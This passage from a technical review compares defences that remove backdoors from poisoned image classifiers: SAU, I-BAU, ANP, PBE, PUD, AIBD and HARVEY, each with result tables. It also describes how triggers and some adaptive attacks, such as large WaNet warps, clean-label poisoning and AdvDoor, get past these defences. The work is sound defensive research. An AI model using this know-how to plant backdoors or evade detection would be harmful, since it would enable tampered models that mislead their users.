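| Tiny-ImageNet, SSBA | 55.22 / 97.71 | 52.47 / 53.47 | 43.36 / 56.53 | 52.52 / 74.77 | 51.85 / 0.11 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, low-frequency | 55.97 / 98.57 | 52.99 / 85.56 | 45.69 / 62.30 | 52.77 / 88.04 | 52.65 / 0.97 |

SAU is the only method in the table that leaves an ASR below 7% for every attack on CIFAR-10. Its average ASR there is 2.51%, compared with 15.32% for I-BAU. On Tiny-ImageNet it fails against WaNet, but its average ASR over the other five attacks is 0.4%. Accuracy falls by an average of 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

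I-BAU assumes that all images share a common trigger, but this explains only some of its failures. On CIFAR-10, it did badly against the input-aware attack, whose triggers vary between images, but it removed most of WaNet and SSBA, whose triggers also vary. On Tiny-ImageNet, it failed against BadNets, which satisfies the assumption. Results for a single network can also be unrepresentative. When the attacker poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 instead of 10%, I-BAU reduced the input-aware attack's ASR to 7.63%.

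SAU also worked against all-to-all attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 1.56% after SAU, compared with 4.82% after I-BAU and 84.23% after Neural Cleanse. With half the training data poisoned, the ASR after SAU was 4.63% for Blend and 2.31% for BadNets.

Wei and colleagues used one set of PGD settings for every attack in the main tests, which is more realistic than the separate settings that Mu and colleagues chose for each backdoor. The choice of settings made little difference on CIFAR-10, where SAU's average ASR stayed between 2.40% and 2.71% across five combinations of norm, budget and step size.

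An attacker who expects SAU might train the backdoored network adversarially, to make adversarial examples harder to find. Wei and colleagues tried this on three backdoors, training with changes of up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels, and SAU still reduced the average ASR from 96.52% to 2.44%. One possible reason is that SAU's own search allows changes of up to 51 levels, which a network trained to resist changes of eight may not resist.

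### When the trigger still causes errors

After SAU, a network can have a low ASR and still misclassify many triggered images. Wei and colleagues also measured the percentage of triggered images that the repaired network assigned to their true class. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it was 88.81%, almost the same as the accuracy on clean images. For Blend on Tiny-ImageNet, it was 25.27%, half the clean accuracy.

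The difference was larger in some other tests. On GTSRB with the low-frequency attack, SAU left an ASR of 0.37% and a clean accuracy of 96.08%, but the network classified only 16.89% of triggered images correctly. After Neural Cleanse, it classified 77.37% of them correctly, so the trigger had not made the signs unrecognisable. With BadNets on CIFAR-10 and a different architecture, VGG19, the ASR after SAU was 0.08%, but the network misclassified two-thirds of the images with the patch.

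SAU's penalty allows the trigger to keep disrupting the network's predictions, even though the network no longer gives the attacker's chosen answer. An attacker targeting a traffic-sign detector might be satisfied with any wrong answer.

### Which part of SAU matters

To separate the effects of the search and the penalty, Wei and colleagues replaced each with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. They trained every combination for 20 passes on Tiny-ImageNet and averaged five runs. The table cells again give ACC and ASR.

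| Search for examples | Training on them | BadNets | Blend | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU's penalty | 50.60 / 0.27 | 51.47 / 1.02 | 51.31 / 0.72 |
| Shared | Correct labels | 37.21 / 0.30 | 38.35 / 1.77 | 36.68 / 0.17 |
| Ordinary | SAU's penalty | 53.05 / 28.57 | 53.16 / 69.22 | 52.57 / 68.65 |
| Ordinary | Correct labels | 46.66 / 2.48 | 46.39 / 38.03 | 46.69 / 13.68 |

Against the Blend attack, ordinary adversarial training left an attack success rate of 38.03%, while full SAU left 1.02%. The SAU figure comes from the conference version of the paper. Wei and colleagues' July 2023 preprint gave it as 0.02%.

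The attack success rate (ASR) is low because of the search for shared examples, and it stays below 2% however the network then trains on them. SAU's penalty mainly preserves accuracy, which is 13 to 15 points higher than when the network trains on the same examples with correct labels.

Combining ordinary adversarial examples with SAU's penalty gives the highest ASR because of how the penalty is calculated. Many ordinary adversarial examples of the network under repair do not fool the backdoored network, so the penalty is zero. If an example fools both networks but they give different wrong answers, the penalty discourages an answer that the network under repair was not giving. In both cases, the network under repair learns little from the example.

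Wei and colleagues treat ordinary adversarial training on a clean set as equivalent to AFT, but AFT computes its perturbations only once and ends with unaltered images. AFT did far better against Blend on Tiny-ImageNet in the tests by Mu and colleagues, so the 38.03% is not a good estimate of how AFT would perform.

### Triggers larger than the budget

SAU left WaNet with an ASR of 85.75% on Tiny-ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the size of the trigger. Moving an edge by a pixel or two can change a pixel from dark to light, so a warp that people barely notice can have a large L∞ norm. WaNet's trigger has an average norm of 0.348 on Tiny-ImageNet, well above the budget of 0.2. On CIFAR-10, where SAU succeeded, the average is 0.172.

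When the trigger exceeds the budget, step 2 of the proof fails. The triggered image is then outside the search space, so the network could respond to the trigger without having any shared adversarial examples within the budget.

Trigger size can't be the whole explanation, because SAU worked against several larger triggers. The SSBA trigger has an average norm of 0.43 on Tiny-ImageNet, and the ASR fell to 0.11%. A white BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 has a norm of 0.67, and the ASR fell to 1.53%. SAU even worked against WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet with a VGG19 network, leaving an ASR of 2.52%.

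A smaller perturbation can evidently substitute for a larger trigger in some networks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the perturbation and the trigger have similar effects on the network's internal features. In their illustration for BadNets, the distance from the triggered image in feature space was 38.75 for a shared adversarial example and 80.55 for an unshared one.

SAU's results also depend on the kind of perturbation. When Wei and colleagues let the search move pixels instead of changing their values, SAU reduced WaNet's ASR on Tiny-ImageNet to 0.7%, but left BadNets at 99.81% and SSBA at 79.72%. An ensemble version randomly picks one of four kinds of perturbation for each batch: pixel movements or changes limited in the L1, L2 or L∞ norm. It reduced ASR to 0.15% for WaNet, 0.49% for BadNets and 0.05% for SSBA, though accuracy was about two to four points lower than with standard SAU.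 A defender who doesn't know the trigger should probably accept that loss of accuracy.

### Different papers, different results

The comparisons so far depend on how well each research group ran the competing methods, and their results for the same method can differ greatly. The table gives the ASR that remained on CIFAR-10 after ANP and Neural Cleanse. The 2022 figures come from Mu and colleagues, the 2023 figures from Wei and colleagues, and the 2025 figures from *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* by Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues. In all three studies, the defender had 5% of the training data.

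| Attack | ANP, 2022 | ANP, 2023 | ANP, 2025 | Neural Cleanse, 2022 | Neural Cleanse, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.66 | 4.88 | 2.67 | 0.83 | 1.27 |
| Blend | 1.81 | 84.88 | 91.12 | 0.63 | 99.92 |
| SIG | 1.27 | 36.42 | – | 1.79 | 98.27 |
| Input-aware | 1.36 | 1.32 | 0.83 | 99.24 | 0.76 |
| WaNet | 0.62 | 2.22 | 1.48 | 99.50 | 7.53 |

The papers' results for ANP agree on three attacks and disagree completely on Blend, and the strength of the overlay may be one reason. Wei and colleagues gave the overlay a weight of 0.2, which makes it visible, and describe this setting as very challenging for all defences. A fainter overlay could leave a backdoor that is easier to remove.

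ANP's pruning threshold could also matter. ANP scores each neuron and removes those that score below the threshold. BackdoorBench, whose code Wei and colleagues used, by default picks the threshold that works best on the test data. A defender can't do this without the trigger, so Wei and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.4 for every network. This seems to have been too low for Blend on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by only half a point and the backdoor survived. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy fell by an average of 15 points, so the same threshold was probably too high there. ANP would look much better with a threshold fitted to each attack.

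In 2022, Neural Cleanse worked on Blend and SIG but failed on the input-aware attack and WaNet, and in 2023 it did the opposite. Such reversals can happen because it repairs a model only if it flags a class, so a small change in score near the cut-off can move the ASR from 1% to 99%. In Wei and colleagues' tests, lowering the poisoning rate from 10% to 5% raised the ASR for the input-aware attack from 0.76% to 90.20%.

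These differences are large enough to change the methods' ranking. ANP is nearly as good as AFT in the 2022 figures, but its average ASR is twice that of I-BAU in the 2023 figures. Each paper also proposes its own method, and researchers have more reason to find good settings for their own method than for the others. A defence that does well in another group's tests is therefore better supported than one with the lowest ASR in its own paper.

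### How SAU and I-BAU have held up

SAU passes that test on two datasets. Iwahana and colleagues compared it with seven existing defences and their own new one, using six attacks. SAU left the lowest average ASR on both CIFAR-10 (1.14%) and GTSRB (0.09%), but it also reduced average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.73% to 89.96%. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that favours weights where small changes barely affect the loss, kept average accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 92.86%, with an average ASR of 2.02% there but 34.09% on GTSRB.

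Which method ranks first depends on how one weighs ASR against accuracy. Both Wei and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues use a defence effectiveness rating (DER), which is

DER = ½(1 + fall in ASR − fall in ACC),

where a rise counts as zero. A point of ASR is worth exactly as much as a point of accuracy. By this measure, SAU drops to third place on CIFAR-10, with 97.40% against 98.41% for FT-SAM and 97.90% for Iwahana and colleagues' method. On GTSRB it leads with 98.62%. An owner who fears a deliberate attack might well accept three points of lost accuracy to remove the last few per cent of ASR, and DER would not reflect that preference.

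Iwahana and colleagues' own method resembles I-BAU, but it looks for the common perturbation in the network's last internal layer instead of in the pixels. For each class, it computes the smallest shift that would move the features of all the clean images into that class. An unusually small shift identifies the backdoor's target, and fine-tuning then trains the network to classify images correctly despite the shift. On CIFAR-10, the ASR afterward was 0.52% for WaNet and 0.38% for the input-aware attack. A trigger whose pixels vary from image to image may still have a common effect on the features, as Karayalçin and colleagues' experiments with vision transformers also suggest. The method worked less well against the simple BadNets patch, leaving an ASR of 10.88%.

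Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) adapt SAU's search for pruning in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, where they describe SAU as a state-of-the-art fine-tuning method. They compare the backdoored network with a copy that lacks the parts most important for clean images. A perturbation that fools both in the same way probably relies on the parts left in the copy, including the backdoor. They allow each pixel to change by up to 1, the full range, so the limit excludes no trigger. They also say that fine-tuning methods persistently struggle to recover correct predictions on triggered images, which agrees with SAU's results on GTSRB.

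I-BAU has performed worse in tests outside its original paper. Poor settings are unlikely to fully explain this, because Wei and colleagues' results for Blend and the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 are close to those of Zeng and colleagues. I-BAU's performance also varies greatly with the network and the dataset. For Blend on GTSRB, it left an ASR of 86.45% on one architecture and 0.79% on another. The loss of accuracy that Abad, Krček and colleagues found when they re-tested I-BAU is consistent with these results. Iwahana and colleagues did not include I-BAU in their comparison.

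## Purifying a model when the only data are poisoned

Adversarial fine-tuning (AFT), I-BAU and SAU all need a clean repair set, which a defender who suspects the training data is poisoned may not have. Progressive Backdoor Erasing (PBE), by Mu and colleagues, starts from the poisoned data and tries to clean the data and the network together. Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), by Niu and colleagues, is its successor.

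Both papers describe this as working without a clean dataset, meaning that the defender has poisoned data and doesn't know which images the attacker altered. PBE needs the whole training set, while PUD can use a sample of it. Neither method helps someone who has only the network's weights. Both also depend on most of the data being clean. In the published tests, nine images in ten had no trigger and a correct label.

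A firm that trains its own network on images from the web is in this position. The assumption that the defender has the poisoned images fits WaNet and the input-aware attack less well, because an attacker who controls the training has no reason to hand them over.

### How PBE alternates between network and data

PBE repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a random repair set from the training data.
2. Run AFT on it, using whatever labels the images have.
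3. Score every image in the training data by how similarly the original backdoored network and the repaired network respond to it.
4. Make the highest-scoring images the new repair set, and return to step 2 with the repaired network.

In the first rounds, Mu and colleagues keep only the top 10% or 20% of the images, because a poorly repaired network gives an unreliable ranking. Later they keep the top 70%, so that the network has more examples to help it recover its accuracy.

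### What happens to an image that carries the trigger

Suppose the first repair set contains 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and 500 of them carry the trigger. One of the 500 is a picture of a dog, labeled "airplane", with a white square in the corner.

For a clean picture of a dog, AFT works as it does with a clean repair set, and the label "dog" weakens the backdoor.

The triggered dog is labeled "airplane", and the network also classifies it as an airplane. PGD therefore raises the loss by pushing the image out of the airplane class, often back to dog, its true class. Fine-tuning then trains the network to classify the perturbed image as an airplane, with the square still in the corner. The network can lower the loss by responding more strongly to the square, which strengthens the backdoor.

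The clean images can outweigh this because there are so many of them. If 40% of their adversarial examples land in the target class, 1,800 examples (0.4 × 4,500) weaken the backdoor and 500 may strengthen it. If only 11% did, the share expected by chance, the two groups would be the same size. These counts are a rough guide, since some examples change the weights more than others.

The second half of AFT, which trains on the unaltered images, is probably the more dangerous. The 500 triggered images are still in the set, labelled "airplane", and now no other image shows the square with a different label. If the first half has just erased the backdoor, the network classifies a triggered dog as a dog, which produces a large loss and pushes it strongly towards relearning the trigger. PBE therefore depends on removing most of the triggered images from the repair set within a few rounds.

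### Ranking images by how much the repair changes them

A repair that works should change the network's response to triggered images and leave its response to clean ones roughly as it was. PBE measures this with the logits, the scores that the network gives each class before it converts them into probabilities. If a is the list of logits from the original backdoored network and b is the list from the repaired one, the score is their cosine similarity:

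S(x) = a·b / (|a|·|b|).

With three classes, airplane, dog and cat, the logits for a clean dog might be (1, 10, 3) before the repair and (1, 8, 3) after it, which gives a score of 0.998. For a triggered dog they might change from (10, 2, 1) to (1, 9, 3), which gives 0.32. The cosine ignores the overall size of the logits, so an image doesn't get a low score just because the repaired network is less confident about it. But an unusual clean dog that the repaired network no longer recognises also gets a low score, so the early repair sets probably contain mostly easy images.

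Mu and colleagues evaluate the ranking by its average precision, which is 1 when every image being sought comes before all the others. In their test against Blend on CIFAR-10, the average precision rose from 0.25 to 0.93 over the rounds. These numbers only make sense for identifying poisoned images, although the paper presents them as a measure of how well PBE identifies clean ones. If 90% of the images are clean, even the worst possible ranking has an average precision of about 0.74 for finding them, so 0.25 would be impossible. For finding the poisoned 10%, a random order would give about 0.10, so 0.25 is weak and 0.93 is good.

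The network improved in a different order. Its attack success rate (ASR) fell quickly in the first rounds, while the later rounds mostly restored clean accuracy (ACC). A weak ranking is evidently enough to begin with, as long as the few images ranked cleanest are mostly clean.

### How well PBE works

The table shows the results of PBE with poisoned data only. Each cell gives ACC and then ASR, in per cent.

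| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.02 / 11.30 | 90.13 / 12.31 | 58.23 / 8.25 |
| Blend | 93.04 / 1.16 | 90.10 / 8.74 | 60.21 / 4.23 |
| SIG | 93.56 / 1.76 | 90.31 / 7.59 | 60.01 / 7.41 |
| Input-aware | 93.01 / 1.12 | 96.68 / 0.99 | – |
| WaNet | 93.67 / 0.86 | 91.23 / 3.63 | 57.98 / 6.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the ASR for Blend, SIG and WaNet was close to what AFT achieved with 2,500 clean images. The lack of clean data worsened results more on the other datasets. On GTSRB, for every attack except the input-aware one, accuracy was about four to five points lower than with clean data, and the ASR was 4 to 26 times as high.

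The figures in the input-aware row match those for AFT with clean data to the second decimal on CIFAR-10, on GTSRB and in the all-to-all test. Two repairs that used different images are unlikely to agree this exactly three times, so Mu and colleagues probably ran one experiment in each case and entered the result twice. Their evidence that PBE works on poisoned data therefore comes from the other four attacks.

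PBE is weakest against BadNets, where the ASR on CIFAR-10 is still 11.30%. Mu and colleagues explain that PBE does not filter out every poisoned image, and that a visible patch can plant a backdoor with only a few. The all-to-all version of the attack supports this explanation, since PBE reduced its ASR to 0.68%. In that version, the poisoned images that escape the filter are divided among ten associations, which may leave too few to establish any one of them.

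### Filters that look for outliers

PUD combines PBE's ranking with an older method that finds poisoned images by looking for outliers among the network's internal features. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced the basic procedure. The defender trains a network on the poisoned data and records the features of all images with the same label. Among the images labelled "airplane", the real airplanes and the triggered images form two groups, and the direction in which the features vary most tends to run from one group to the other. The defender scores each image by how far it lies from the average along that direction, removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

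The supporting theory requires that the poisoned images make up less than half of the group. If 5,000 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned at random, about 4,500 images from other classes are added to the 5,000 real airplanes under the label "airplane". About 5,000 of these 9,500 images, or 53%, carry the trigger, so the triggered images are no longer the outliers.

SPECTRE, the filter that PUD uses, estimates the normal variation of the features with statistics that a minority of unusual images cannot easily distort. This makes the poisoned images stand out more. However, when *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) planted backdoors in small synthetic training sets, SPECTRE failed to separate poisoned from clean images on CIFAR-10.

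### What PUD adds to the loop

PUD starts with a backdoored network and a small poisoned repair set. In the main tests, the repair set was a random 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, about 500 of them poisoned. SPECTRE first removes the images it flags as suspicious. Each round then runs AFT as in PBE, with three additions.

The first is a second network, the teacher, whose weights η are a running average of the weights θ of the network under repair:

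η ← α·η + (1 − α)·θ.

Earlier research had found that averaging a network's weights makes it more robust to adversarial examples. During fine-tuning, PUD also penalises differences between the outputs of the two networks, and the defender keeps the teacher at the end. Niu and colleagues set α to 0.99 at first, so that the early, poorly repaired versions soon count for little in the average, and to 0.999 later. Their algorithm shows one update per round, but after ten such updates the starting weights would still make up 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of the average, so the update presumably follows every training step instead, as in the mean-teacher method they adapted.

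The second addition is to the filtering. Ranking images by cosine similarity removes most of the poisoned ones, and SPECTRE then searches the rest, where poisoned images are easier to detect.

Finally, PUD makes use of the images it has removed. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a triggered dog labelled "airplane", and PUD raises it, by gradient ascent. With θ′ for the weights of the backdoored network, it chooses θ to

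minimise −L(f(x), y) + β·Σ ω_k·|θ_k − θ′_k|

over the removed images. The loss L has no upper limit, so raising it freely would soon ruin the network. The second term prevents this by penalising each weight for moving away from its old value. The penalty factor ω_k is larger for weights that strongly affect the loss, and β sets the strength of the penalty as a whole.

Gradient ascent is harmful when the filter makes a mistake. If the filter removes a clean image of a dog, PUD trains the network to stop classifying that image as a dog.

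### Which additions help

Niu and colleagues added the three parts to PBE separately, using the Blend attack on CIFAR-10. In the table, robust accuracy is the percentage of adversarial examples that the network classifies correctly, and running time is relative to PBE's.

| Method | ACC | ASR | Robust accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBE | 90.88 | 1.15 | 50.64 | 1.00 |
| PBE + teacher | 90.36 | 0.84 | 56.74 | 1.21 |
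| PBE + SPECTRE | 92.36 | 1.02 | 61.13 | 1.32 |
| PBE + gradient ascent | 90.61 | 0.48 | 50.67 | 1.16 |
| PUD (all three) | 92.01 | 0.55 | 59.35 | 1.92 |

SPECTRE and the teacher mainly improve robust accuracy, and gradient ascent mainly lowers the ASR. But the choice of attack limits what we can learn about backdoor removal from this comparison, because PBE had already reduced the backdoor to roughly the level of ordinary mistakes. A clean network with 90.88% accuracy would have an ASR of about 1% if its errors were spread evenly. The same test on BadNets, where PBE left more of the backdoor, would have been more informative.

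The larger gain is in how many poisoned images PUD finds. The next table gives the number found in the 10% sample, out of 500.

| Attack | PBE's ranking | SPECTRE | PUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 455 | 488 | 499 |
| Blend | 483 | 492 | 500 |
| SIG | 473 | 489 | 500 |

For BadNets, PBE's ranking misses 45 poisoned images. If the filter keeps all 4,500 clean images, about 1% of the remaining set is poisoned. PUD misses one poisoned image, which would make that share about 0.02%.

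In the full training set, which has 5,000 poisoned images, the order of the two separate methods reverses. For BadNets, PBE's ranking finds 4,941 of the poisoned images, SPECTRE finds 4,259, and PUD finds 4,992. Niu and colleagues conclude that SPECTRE performs poorly when there are many poisoned images and that the two methods complement each other. But both sets appear to be 10% poisoned, so a higher concentration of poison would not explain why SPECTRE did worse on the larger one.

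They also tried AdvDoor, an attack whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation designed to evade this kind of filter. SPECTRE found only 2,740 of the 5,000 poisoned images, but PBE's ranking found 4,940 and PUD found 4,988. Nobody has reported a comparable test with a trigger designed to evade PBE's ranking. Abad and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

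All these counts leave out the clean images that each filter removed by mistake, so a filter that discarded every image would also score 500 out of 500. The repaired network's accuracy is indirect evidence that PUD does not do this, because it couldn't have stayed at 92% to 94% on CIFAR-10 if PUD had discarded most of the clean data or trained against it.

### Why PBE has two results for BadNets

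Niu and colleagues report an ASR for PBE on BadNets of 3.41% in one comparison and 11.30% in another, because the defender had different data in each. The table compares the two settings on CIFAR-10, with ACC first and then ASR.

| Attack | PBE, 10% sample | PBE, full training set | PUD, 10% sample | PUD, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.91 / 3.41 | 94.02 / 11.30 | 93.34 / 1.44 | 93.51 / 1.10 |
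| Blend | 90.88 / 1.15 | 93.04 / 1.16 | 92.01 / 0.55 | 94.26 / 0.91 |
| SIG | 89.35 / 3.53 | 93.56 / 1.76 | 92.48 / 0.31 | 92.78 / 0.38 |
| Input-aware | 92.33 / 0.57 | – | 92.32 / 0.53 | – |
| WaNet | 93.84 / 0.83 | 89.30 / 6.70 | 94.07 / 0.76 | 94.03 / 0.99 |

The defender had a finished network and the random 10% sample for the 3.41%, but the whole training set for the 11.30%, as in the original PBE experiments. The 11.30% and the accuracy beside it are identical to the figures Mu and colleagues published in 2022, so Niu and colleagues seem to have copied them. Before repair, the BadNets network had an ASR of 98.97% in the new comparison but 100% in the 2022 paper, so PBE and PUD probably did not repair the same network. The PBE figures for WaNet, however, are new and much worse, with an ASR of 6.70% instead of 0.86%.

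The smaller set led to the lower ASR, although the counts suggest that a larger share of its images were poisoned. The 59 poisoned images that PBE's ranking missed in the full training set would make up only about 0.13% of what remained, compared with about 1% in the sample. The difference in ASR may come from the fine-tuning. The repair with 11.30% ASR kept six points more accuracy than the one with 3.41%, and gentler fine-tuning could have preserved both the accuracy and more of the backdoor.

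PUD did better than PBE in almost every cell, and on the 10% sample it also compared well with AFT on clean data. Its ASR was lower than AFT's for Blend, SIG and the input-aware attack, and slightly higher for BadNets and WaNet. On GTSRB, its accuracy was two to four points higher than AFT's. But AFT used 2,500 images, while PUD used twice as many, about 4,500 of them clean. A fair test of poisoned against clean data would use the same number of clean images for both methods.

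The full training set also allows a comparison with defenses that filter out suspicious images and train a new network on the rest. For Blend, SPECTRE missed 176 of the 5,000 poisoned images, and the new network had an ASR of 39.67%. For SIG, it missed only 151, yet the ASR was 98.17%. Retraining therefore needs an almost perfect filter, because a few missed images can plant the backdoor again. PUD also starts by training a network on SPECTRE-filtered data, but it then removes the backdoor that survives.

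### Relabelling the images that resist PGD

Yin and colleagues' defence, AIBD, uses the adversarial attack PGD to find triggered images rather than to turn clean images into substitutes for them. PGD needs more steps to change the predicted class of a triggered image than of a clean one, and the new class is often the image's true class. AIBD can therefore treat images that need many steps as suspicious and relabel them with the new class.

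The defender first trains a network on all the poisoned data, backdoor included, and runs PGD on every training image. For each one, they record the number of steps k before the prediction changes and the class that the network then predicts. To widen the gap between triggered and clean images, they multiply k by

1 − sigmoid(g),

where g is the size of the loss gradient at the original image. The network is usually very sure about a triggered image, which makes g small and the factor close to 0.5. Suppose a triggered image takes 12 steps with g near 0, and a clean one takes four steps with g = 3. The adjusted values are 6 and 0.19, so a threefold gap becomes a thirtyfold one.

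The defender must then decide how many of the highest-ranked images to treat as poisoned without knowing the poisoning rate. AIBD starts at q = 20% and lowers it two percentage points at a time. For each q, the defender gives the suspected images their new labels, trains for a few passes and measures accuracy. If the true rate is 10%, a q of 20% gives new labels to at least 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. These labels are all wrong, because PGD stops only when the network makes an error, so accuracy drops. As q falls towards the true rate, accuracy recovers and levels off. If q falls further, triggered images with the attacker's label return to the training data and the ASR rises, which the defender can't see. Yin and colleagues therefore choose the largest q at which accuracy is stable. Measuring accuracy requires some images with trustworthy labels, although a held-out part of the poisoned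 data might be enough, since most of it is clean.

On CIFAR-10, AIBD reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.73% to 0.33%, and average accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.0%. On GTSRB, the ASR fell from 99.62% to 0.08%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was low from the start because Yin and colleagues trained without the usual random crops and flips, which can weaken a trigger.

On average, AIBD's filter flagged 98.35% of the poisoned images (roughly 4,900) and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean ones (roughly 600). An older method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), flags images that the network learns unusually quickly. In the same test, it flagged 90.90% of the poisoned images and 1.08% of the clean ones.

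Relabelling seems to make AIBD more tolerant of missed images. For BadNets, AIBD missed 167 poisoned images (3.34%), more than the 59 that PBE's ranking missed in the full training set, but the ASR was only 0.28%. After PBE removes the images it suspects, the missed ones are the only examples of the patch left in the data, and all of them are labelled "airplane". AIBD's training data also contain about 4,800 images that show the patch with different labels, or 29 for each missed image. The two methods differ in other respects too, so this is only a likely explanation.

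Yin and colleagues tested how much the choice of label matters by treating the flagged images in three ways. The averages are for the six attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Treatment of flagged images | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 78.52 | 2.77 |
| Random labels | 83.24 | 1.26 |
| Labels from PGD | 84.99 | 0.33 |

Random labels already remove most of the backdoor, because any mixture of labels breaks the link between the trigger and one class. PGD labels are better but not essential, which matters for datasets with many classes. In the CIFAR-100 transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues examined, only about 20% to 50% of triggered images returned to their true class, so half or more of the new labels would be wrong.

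Gradient ascent hurt accuracy much more here than in PUD. Under the Blend attack, accuracy fell to 67.69%, while PUD's version lowered PBE's accuracy by only 0.27 points. PUD penalizes changes to the weights, which is a plausible reason for the difference.

AIBD leaves a higher ASR when the attacker poisons only 1% of the data. Yin and colleagues suggest that a weaker backdoor makes triggered images harder to tell from clean ones. The search also stops at q = 2%, so at least half of the flagged images would be clean. When Abad and colleagues re-tested the method, it collapsed on CIFAR-100, which is a further reason for caution about using it outside the two datasets in the original paper.

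### Poisoned images with correct labels

PBE, PUD and AIBD all rely on triggered images having false labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. If a real airplane carries the trigger, both the backdoored and the repaired network should classify it as an airplane, so their predictions give PBE little basis for ranking it as poisoned. AIBD would replace a correct label with a wrong one. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) counts these attacks among the most troublesome, partly because they also defeat simple spectral filters.

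Mu and colleagues cite their result for SIG as evidence that PBE can handle clean-label attacks, but they may not have tested it against one. SIG was originally a clean-label attack. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a clean-label attack on 10% of the data would have to alter every image of the target class, which was airplane. PUD found all 5,000 SIG images in the full training set. If the attack had been clean-label, removing them would have left no airplanes for the repair, and a network that never recognises one of the ten classes can be at most 90% accurate. The repaired network was 92.78% accurate. Most likely, the attack altered images from several classes and gave them false labels. Yin and colleagues seem to have done the same, because their SIG images, once perturbed, were classified as their true classes, which were not the target.

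### Later methods that strengthen the backdoor first

Several later defences also work with only poisoned data, but they find the poisoned images without adversarial examples. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a separately trained model that matches images with text, to split the data. It partly targets attacks whose poisoned images look the same as clean ones. Earlier methods of this kind are less effective against these attacks.

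PBE weakens the backdoor in a copy of the network and looks for images whose predictions change. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) instead strengthens the backdoor by making the network unlearn some of its clean images, so that the poisoned images are easier to identify.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) develops this idea further in a method called HARVEY. HARVEY first trains a network normally for 20 passes and takes the half of the data that it fits best, since networks tend to learn poisoned images more easily than clean ones. It then trains a new network on this half and uses gradient ascent to make the network unlearn the other half. After each round, an image counts as suspicious if the network gives its label a probability above one half. The best-fitting half of the suspicious images becomes the training set for the next round. After about ten rounds, the network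 has learned the backdoor and little else.

Such a network also tends to accept clean images of the target class, since it has learned to predict that class. HARVEY therefore checks the suspicious images again with the network from the first round, which still distinguishes real airplanes from triggered images. It returns the real airplanes to the clean set, then trains a new network on that set alone.

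With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 0.49% and 1.22% for six attacks, and accuracy fell by at most 0.73 points. The lowest ASR was for a clean-label attack that poisoned half of the target class's images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the highest ASR was 0.48%. In the same tests, ABL left WaNet with an ASR of 55.81% on CIFAR-10 and Blend with an ASR of 99.99% on Tiny-ImageNet.

HARVEY finds nearly all the poisoned images by discarding many clean ones as well. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it found all 5,000, but only 55.69% of the images it discarded were poisoned. It threw away about 4,000 clean images, or 9% of them, but the final accuracy was still 93.34%. Losing clean images evidently does much less harm than missing poisoned ones when the dataset is this large. For a defender with only 5,000 images, the loss might do too much harm.

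The whole procedure took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training. Zhao and Wressnegger did not compare HARVEY with PBE, PUD or AIBD, so there is no direct test of whether adversarial examples find poisoned images better than a deliberately strengthened backdoor does. HARVEY's results suggest that adversarial examples are unnecessary for a defender who has the full training set and can retrain from scratch. They are more clearly useful in PUD's main setting, where the defender has a trained network and a poisoned sample too small to train a new one.

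## How few clean images are enough

Someone who downloads a backdoored network usually has none of its training data, but may be able to collect some clean images. These need not come from the training set, and Zeng and colleagues took theirs from outside it. Most published repairs use about 5% as many images as the training set contains. For CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 labelled images, compared with ten for one image per class.

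### SAU with 2,500 images and with ten

Wei and colleagues tested SAU on progressively smaller sets of clean images. SAU unlearns adversarial examples that fool the original and the repaired network in the same way. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with ACC followed by ASR in each cell, both in per cent.

| Clean images | Share of training set | BadNets | Blend | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
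| Before repair | – | 91.32 / 95.03 | 93.47 / 99.92 | 93.19 / 99.28 |
| 2,500 | 5% | 90.24 / 1.30 | 91.09 / 3.83 | 87.19 / 2.98 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 89.24 / 1.31 | 88.82 / 2.53 | 88.00 / 6.79 |
| 500 | 1% | 83.04 / 2.17 | 87.71 / 5.41 | 88.69 / 2.84 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 67.86 / 1.41 | 73.95 / 11.62 | 66.69 / 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 51.43 / 14.38 | 43.54 / 0.00 | 54.95 / 12.62 |

SAU removes most of the backdoor at every clean-set size tested, but the network quickly loses more accuracy as the number of clean images falls. With 500 images, accuracy is 4.5 to 8.3 points lower than before the repair. With 50 images, it is 20 to 27 points lower, and with ten, the network misclassifies about half of all ordinary images.

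Small differences between the first few rows mean little, because SAU's accuracy with 2,500 images against the low-frequency attack was 87.19% in this table but 90.32% in the main comparison.

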